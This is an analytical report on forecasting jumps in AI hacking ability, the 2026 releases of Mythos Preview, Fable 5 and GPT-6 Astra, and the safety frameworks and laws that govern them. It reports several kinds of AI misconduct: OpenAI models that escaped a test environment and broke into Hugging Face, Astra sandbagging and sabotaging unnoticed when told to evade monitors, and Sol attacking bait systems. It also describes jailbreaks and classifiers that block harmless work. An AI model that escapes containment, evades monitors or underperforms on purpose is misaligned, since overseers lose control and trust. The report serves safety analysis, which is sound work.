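Models may score zero on a small test even when their true success rate is already rising. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured these low rates by sampling answers until a model got one right. They used the tiny success rates of small models to predict how well a 2.4-billion-parameter model would write code before they trained it, with a deviation of 0.05%.

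Suppose the odds of success on a task rise fivefold from each checkpoint to the next, starting from a success rate of 0.1%. An evaluator makes 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Success rate | Chance that all 50 attempts fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 78% | about 600 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 29% | about 120 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.3% | 26 |
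| 5 | 38% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 76% | almost 0 | 3 |

About three times out of four, the evaluator sees no successes at either of the first two checkpoints and has no sign that the odds of success have risen fivefold. The ability is obvious by the fourth checkpoint, and by the sixth the model succeeds in three out of four attempts.

A single success shows that the task is possible, but not how fast the success rate is rising. To expect ten successes at each of the first two checkpoints, an evaluator needs about 10,000 attempts at the first and 2,000 at the second. Even then, a forecast for the sixth checkpoint would have a 95% interval from about 6% to 99%, because extending the line magnifies the small errors in the two estimates. Another 410 attempts at the third checkpoint would narrow the interval to between roughly 34% and 95%. The forecast for the next checkpoint is much better than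 the forecast for the sixth, and it takes fewer attempts to improve as success becomes more common.

All of this assumes that the odds of success grow steadily. If the model acquires the skill suddenly, even a large number of early attempts may give no warning.

Cost is the other obstacle. At $10 per attempt, a typical price for AISI's longer runs on short hacking tasks, 3,000 attempts cost $30,000. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500,000. They would also take more than five years if the evaluator ran them one after another.

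Splitting a task into stages can reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate a low success rate. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a model that starts at the beginning of any stage completes it 10% of the time. The full success rate is 0.1%. With 39 attempts at each stage, 117 in all, the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at every stage, and can multiply the three estimated rates to estimate the full one. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. It underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because its assumptions about how a model gets through a task were too restrictive. A model may find a route that the evaluator did not divide into stages, and on Zero Energy there was no planned route to divide.

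AISI is developing methods to forecast how agents will perform with large token budgets from their results with smaller ones. It found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. These methods could help evaluators estimate what a current model can do with more resources, which is a different problem from predicting what its successor can do.

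### Level, date and effect

A forecast of general ability doesn't predict when a model will first solve a given task or how much harm will follow, though people often treat it as if it did. Astra's general level was predictable to within a point, but even the people who built Zero Energy could not predict when a model would first solve it, and they expected it to last much longer.

When models will solve a task is hard to forecast because the date depends on both the task's difficulty and the test's set-up. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold error in estimating how long the task takes a person shifts the forecast by more than nine months. The token limit can matter even more, since the frontier's estimated horizon is about seven times as long under the larger of AISI's two limits, a difference equivalent to about 13 months of progress. Even the order in which models will solve tasks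 is uncertain, as the results for Irregular's difficulty tiers showed.

A model's effects in the world depend on who has it, what they spend and how defenders respond. Reports of serious software vulnerabilities at 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had just given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits so that they could secure their software. Reports may have increased because better models found more flaws, or because the credits paid for a search that older models could have done. A forecast of Mythos Preview's test scores would not have predicted either the spending or the number of reports.

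Some effects depend on when open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was 4 months behind the leading closed models on narrow hacking tasks and 7 months behind on cyber ranges. If these gaps had held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview's April level between August and November. A sharp jump by a closed model can widen the gap, so the estimate is least reliable just after a jump.

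For release planning, the forecast of general ability is the most useful of the three, because a developer can make it months ahead and knows roughly when the next model is due. The developer then has to allow for hacking ability being ahead of the general trend. In April, safeguards built for the central forecast on Epoch AI's hacking index would have been about 7 months, and perhaps as many as 13, behind Mythos Preview. Forecasts of when a model will solve one particular task are too imprecise to schedule a release around. Forecasts of effects matter more for deciding how long to restrict access, since a restriction achieves less once others have an equally capable model.

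None of these forecasts gives a date for OpenAI's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can exploit many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. No test score corresponds exactly to either ability, so there is no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI tested Astra itself and found that it could not rule out "Critical" for the model.

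Such tests are more reliable than a forecast, but they can come late. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, as Constantin reports, only days before OpenAI launched it.

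## How were the models released, and what did holding back achieve?

A developer that discovers a jump only when it tests a nearly finished model can still decide who gets the model and when. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, because of "concerns about malicious applications", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It released four versions of increasing size, ending with the full one in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When the largest version came out, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't establish whether the caution prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous. Developers in 2026 mostly kept to a single model and gradually opened it to more users or added functions, rather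 than releasing larger models in stages.

### Mythos Preview: selected defenders only

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for all of them and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

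By then Anthropic had the results of its Firefox tests. Several weeks of searching had also turned up thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Outsiders could check few of these claims, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would also help attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April.

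Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to start first. It also had no safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less dangerous Opus model. At least one independent developer agreed with the decision the same day (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

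### GPT-5.5: broad release 16 days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted tests of hacking ability and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI rated the model "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical", and tightened its controls on risky requests and repeated misuse, according to SecurityBrief UK.

The public did not learn until about a week later how close GPT-5.5 was to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two models as performing equally well.

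On May 7, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) says it is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Approved users still could not get help stealing passwords or writing malware. Users get access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program OpenAI describes as based on identity and trust.

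Axios presents the two releases as different approaches to the same problem. Anthropic limited who could use its model, while OpenAI let everyone use GPT-5.5 but limited what most people could do with it. The models were also less alike than AISI's range suggested, with Mythos Preview clearly ahead on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The lack of a known disaster after GPT-5.5's release is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could have safely released Mythos Preview in the same way.

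### Fable 5: the same class of model, with a fallback

In its May 22 progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic stated that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. By then, it judged its new safeguards robust enough. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

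Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted.

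In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when the classifiers were on and nobody tried to evade them. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. AISI made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short test.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, can also be dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. But in scores Epoch AI collected, it completed 16.6% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 needs its own safeguards because sending requests to it reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it.

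Fable 5 stayed online for three days. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. As background to the ban, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit.

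Anthropic's tests suggested the finding was minor. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. These claims come from the company itself, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

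The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that before lifting the order, the government had let some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5.

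Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could already do the same.

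### GPT-6 Astra: from August 7 to September 3

Two separate events delayed GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its training systems.

The other event resulted from Astra's own hacking tests. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security rules, which required isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, the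 files needed to run a copy. OpenAI also added automated monitors that read Astra's written reasoning whenever it acts as an agent, including during training.

These measures began 25 days before OpenAI was sure it needed them. If it had waited for proof that Astra met the "Critical" level, the work would have continued under the old rules for most of August. Smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls during the pause, and on August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

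On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" level, the first of its models to do so. It also judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, and would almost always get one from Sol. Refusals alone are therefore weak protection against a persistent attacker. OpenAI also uses classifiers, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and looks for patterns of misuse across conversations.

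Other safeguards were meant to stop Astra from doing harm without a malicious user. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test that its agents had been running when they attacked Hugging Face, and added surrounding systems as bait that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack these systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

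The phased release began on September 3. Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions, and a wider group of defenders was due to get them later.

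Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened this rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. But nine weeks passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, while OpenAI planned only days between Astra's first users and its paying customers. The first users therefore had little time to fix anything before paying customers got access, and OpenAI relied mostly on its safeguards and the limits it kept on hacking functions.

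One of those safeguards also had a known weakness on the day of release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these results came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The lower count is reassuring only if the monitors catch about the same share of each model's misbehavior, and the other results cast some doubt on that.

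### Delays over a model's behavior

A developer may delay a model because of how it behaves, as well as because of dangerous abilities. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in because models had acted outside their task. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, while it set stricter safety and security requirements for the environment in which they ran. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test for Astra and similar models, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend and can block even internal use.

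Staged release to trusted users reduces the risk of deliberate misuse, but it does little to stop a model from deceiving people or exceeding its instructions, which can happen with trusted users too. Defenders may even be more exposed to this risk, because they give the model access to sensitive systems.

### Did the head start make software safer?

Nobody can count the attacks that restricted access prevented. Skeptics point out that GPT-5.5's public release caused no catastrophe. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, offers other explanations. The safeguards may have worked, most break-ins may still be undiscovered, criminals may be slow to change their methods, or Mythos Preview may have been far more capable than GPT-5.5.

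The number of flaws defenders found is easier to measure. Epoch AI counted severe vulnerabilities at 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview through Glasswing and found that they were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to grow because flaws often enter public records some time after they are discovered.

Glasswing's credits may explain part of the rise. Mozilla's work on Firefox gives a rough idea of how much the model added. By Wiblin's estimate, Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when it had a new harness and Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423, up to 271 of them through its work with Mythos Preview. This comparison is better than most because the software and the organization stayed the same, but Mozilla had more practice by April and may have searched more that month.

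By contrast, Mythos Preview found little in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already run several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools had. That conclusion is fair for curl, but it applies less to software that nobody had searched so thoroughly, where many more flaws may remain.

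The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that finding flaws requires less skill than Anthropic's announcement implied, although recognizing a flaw someone else has already found is easier than finding it first in a large body of code.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear. Its skill at writing exploits still helped defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so the people who check each report lose less time to false alarms.

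### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, most findings never reached that stage. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public totals for May 22. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) re-examined them nearly five months after the April launch.

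| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The two figures for fixes come from parts of Anthropic's records that don't agree. They imply that maintainers fixed between one and three flaws a day over the summer. At that pace, maintainers would need between one and a half and five and a half years to fix the flaws Anthropic had already reported, not counting the more than 20,000 it hadn't reported.

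Patching was slow because it depended on people. Someone has to reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write a report before a maintainer, often a volunteer, can design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks, but only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported by May 22 had a patch. The average can't include flaws that were still unpatched, so the typical delay must be longer.

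Some of the effort also went into findings that mattered less than they first seemed. Outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. Garrity later compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' on flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Mythos Preview may judge severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI says, but by these figures it still often rated flaws too high.

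Companies that fix their own code patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, shipped more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. That is many times the number of open-source fixes from five months of Glasswing, which used a stronger model. Early access to the stronger model probably helped large software companies within weeks, but for open-source projects it mostly added to the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

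### How long did the lead last?

The size of Mythos Preview's lead over public models depends on the measure. On AISI's range, GPT-5.5 nearly matched the first version of Mythos Preview 16 days after the April announcement. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was still behind by three to four months of progress at the earlier trend's pace. Neither figure measures how long attackers had to wait for a comparable model, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both came with safeguards.

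Open-weight models matter more for that purpose. Users can remove their safeguards and run them unobserved, and the developer can't switch them off as Anthropic did with Fable 5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. This puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

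With the same lag of 4 to 7 months after the April jump, open-weight models would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research group IAPS, similarly expected Chinese models to reach that level by November or sooner. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump. If they had instead stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level about 7 months later, between March and June 2027, because Mythos Preview was that far ahead of the trend.

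Price is unlikely to deter attackers. A full-length run on The Last Ones range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open-weight models. DeepSeek's model did much worse, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Even a lead of several months is short for organizations that update slowly. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% installed patches at least once a month, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw on April 7, and it took two weeks to report and two more to fix. A power plant that installs updates every three months might not be safe until early August. By the earliest of these estimates, attackers could have a comparable open-weight model by then.

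Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. According to figures IAPS cites, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Releasing many patches at once can therefore put organizations that are slow to install them at greater risk until they catch up.

### Objections and replies

IAPS objects that Glasswing left out many defenders who most needed help. The known partners were mainly large technology companies. Makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, did not appear to be among them, although their products run power grids and water plants. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so most independent researchers could not afford it without credits.

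Anthropic could reply that it searched open-source projects itself and offered their maintainers a way to apply for access. It also cut the price by more than half with Mythos 5. Wider access would probably not have helped the maintainers who had asked for fewer reports. The reply is weaker for industrial equipment, whose makers could have used the model to fix their own products if they had been given access.

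Restricted access also gives the developer power over other companies. Anthropic chose whose software would become safer first, and it knew of thousands of unreported flaws in other people's code. In April, it suggested in its announcement that an independent body might eventually take over this work. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This makes the process more open, but Anthropic still runs it. Giving the choice to a government doesn't guarantee a better process, as the order of June 12 showed. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

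Another complaint is that the restriction was mainly good marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Garrity later found inconsistencies in Anthropic's own records, which support that objection, though Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject.

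The charge that Anthropic's claims were marketing is more plausible for some claims than for others. As Schneier suspected, there is little independent evidence that Mythos Preview found more flaws than a cheaper model would have. There is strong evidence that it was better at exploiting them, much of it from AISI and academic tests. Wiblin adds that Anthropic's hashes commit it to claims that outsiders will eventually be able to check, which would be a strange choice for a company that was bluffing. He also withdrew his own claim that the model could "break into almost any computer on Earth". Finding serious flaws in every major system doesn't prove that a model can combine them into a successful attack, and iPhones are especially hard to break into.

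Wiblin thinks Anthropic could probably have given everyone access in April with very strict safeguards. Fable 5 is evidence that such a release was possible by June. But Anthropic believed in May that no company had adequate safeguards yet, and an earlier release would have relied on less tested ones.

Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about hacking or biology. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could have paid for the new model and rarely received its answers. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

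Both companies have defended this as a temporary tradeoff for an earlier release. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and promised to narrow them later. But the first major change, after the June order, made them block more. Security professionals who qualify for the October program get less restrictive classifiers, while everyone else has to wait for Anthropic to make the classifiers more accurate.

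## What do company policies and laws require when capability jumps?

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their 2026 release decisions under rules they had written themselves. These rules, often called frontier safety frameworks, define levels of dangerous ability and state what the company will do when a model reaches one.

### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

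OpenAI runs automated tests before each release of a frontier model. It also tests agents for internal use that substantially improve on earlier ones, and existing models when it significantly changes how people can use them. Before each test, OpenAI decides which score would suggest that a model has reached a given capability level. An internal panel reviews the results, can ask experts to investigate further, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

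The framework has no testing calendar and no numerical safety margin, although OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, describes another precaution the company has taken, which is to treat a model as having reached a capability level when it can't rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August.

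Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on published reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

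The version that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns hacking, so a jump in hacking ability like Mythos Preview's would not cross a threshold by itself.

The research threshold is unusual in depending partly on the speed of progress. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as last year, but a doubling alone would not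 meet the threshold. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It weakened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

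The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with jumps most directly. The company sets an alert threshold on its tests, low enough that a model should not reach a dangerous level between two rounds of testing without first triggering the alert. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. In the first version, from May 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts better training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. In the September 2025 version, it promises regular tests but sets no fixed interval.

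| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test? | A release, a major internal agent or a significant change in use | A scheduled Risk Report, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Regular checks, or signs of an exceptional gain |
| How often? | Before each covered release | Reports every 3 to 6 months | No fixed interval |
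| Safety margin? | No stated size | None stated | Yes, the alert threshold |
| What if a level can't be ruled out? | In practice, OpenAI has treated it as reached | No general rule, but the sabotage threshold applies once sabotage is plausible | An alert starts a response plan before there is proof |
| Internal use? | Yes, with the strictest rules at Critical | Yes, for misalignment and automated research | Large-scale use, for levels related to AI research |

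Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists four limitations of its misalignment analysis, one of which is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and undermine the company's safety argument.

### What "Critical" means for hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model that can break into only one well-protected browser doesn't meet this condition, nor does one that finds only minor flaws in many products.

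The second condition is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The model need not be able to attack many different systems.

High is a much lower bar. A model qualifies if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI has no level between High and Critical, so High covers a wide range of ability.

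OpenAI gives no numbers for words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel". For the first condition, it published evidence from a hardened browser, a hardened operating system, and a benchmark run in which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are serious, but they may not amount to "many" systems. The Astra models' break-in at Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition because they were given only a general goal, but the lack of active defenders and the setup error weaken that evidence.

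The framework lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence together, so it can act before tests have confirmed every part of the definition. But this makes it hard for outsiders to check the decision or predict when another model will reach the level.

### The promise to halt development

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

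OpenAI had not finished updating its safety rules when it first warned that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on August 18, eleven days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, states that some Astra training and testing continued because it met new security requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused.

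At that point OpenAI suspected, but had not confirmed, that the model had reached the Critical capability level, so the strict rule may not have applied. If it did, OpenAI kept its promise only if the August controls count as the missing standard, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

Under OpenAI's new controls, when monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for models at least as capable as Sol, some of which it previously left out. It uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

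In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, OpenAI also argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. At the time, the company was still writing a framework to make this a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, outlines separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

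### How a model can skip a level

A model can go from below High to above Critical between two tests. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, this could happen as follows:

1. A model scores just below High in its pre-release tests.
2. OpenAI trains a successor. The framework calls for testing a version during development only if forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk. The forecast follows the past trend, so OpenAI doesn't schedule a test.
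3. The successor gains the ability partway through training, and staff start using it.
4. The pre-release tests show that the model is already above Critical. It needed safeguards during development, but that work is nearly finished.

The rule on internal agents could catch the problem at step 3, but only if someone notices that the new agent is a substantial advance. The monitoring OpenAI added in 2026 could detect misbehavior, but it could miss a dangerous ability that the model hasn't used.

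An invented example shows how much capability could change between tests. Suppose High corresponds to a time horizon of 4 hours on hacking tasks and Critical to 16 hours. Suppose also that a company tests every six months and its current model has a horizon of 3.9 hours.

| Progress over the next six months | Horizon at the next test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 6.6 hours | High |
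| Doubling every 4.7 months | 9.4 hours | High |
| Doubling every 4.7 months, plus a jump worth 7 months | 26.5 hours | Critical |

The two doubling times are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, and the 7 months is Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. Steady progress at either pace takes the model into High, which gives the company some warning, but the jump takes it past both levels at once.

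A safety margin can be too small even without a jump. Suppose the same company sets an alert at 8 hours, half the Critical level, and a model scores 7.9. At the slower pace, which AISI estimated in November 2025, a successor released six months later would reach 13.3 hours and trigger the alert while still below Critical. At the faster pace, which AISI estimated in February 2026, the successor would reach 19.1 hours and already be above Critical when it triggered the alert.

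Anthropic's reporting schedule leaves a different gap. A Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose one report covers models up to January 1 and is published on January 31, and the next is published on July 31. A model that staff begin using on January 2 might not appear in a regular report for almost seven months. The extra 30-day analysis is meant to close this gap, but its deadline runs from when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, not from when staff start using it. The protection therefore depends on early testing, and the August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment.

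### What the law requires

The three company frameworks are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its code of practice, which is a voluntary way to show compliance. The Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

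California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves it to each developer to define levels of dangerous ability.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test? | A release, plus points during development that the company chooses | The company's own framework, with a public report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
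| How often? | A review of the report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | A yearly review of the framework, and a summary of risks from internal use every three months by default |
| Safety margin? | Required, but the company chooses its size | Not required |
| What if a level can't be ruled out? | The margin must allow for uncertainty | The company decides |
| Internal use? | Partly, mainly during development of a model for the market | Yes |

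The EU code comes closest to providing for jumps. Companies that follow it estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk level they have already reached, and leave a margin for gains in ability after a test. But a company that expects steady progress can choose a margin too small for a jump and still follow the code. The six-month review also has exceptions. OpenAI says it need not update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

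New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and lets developers set levels, test dates and margins. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Under California's law, a sudden rise in test scores is not by itself a reportable incident.

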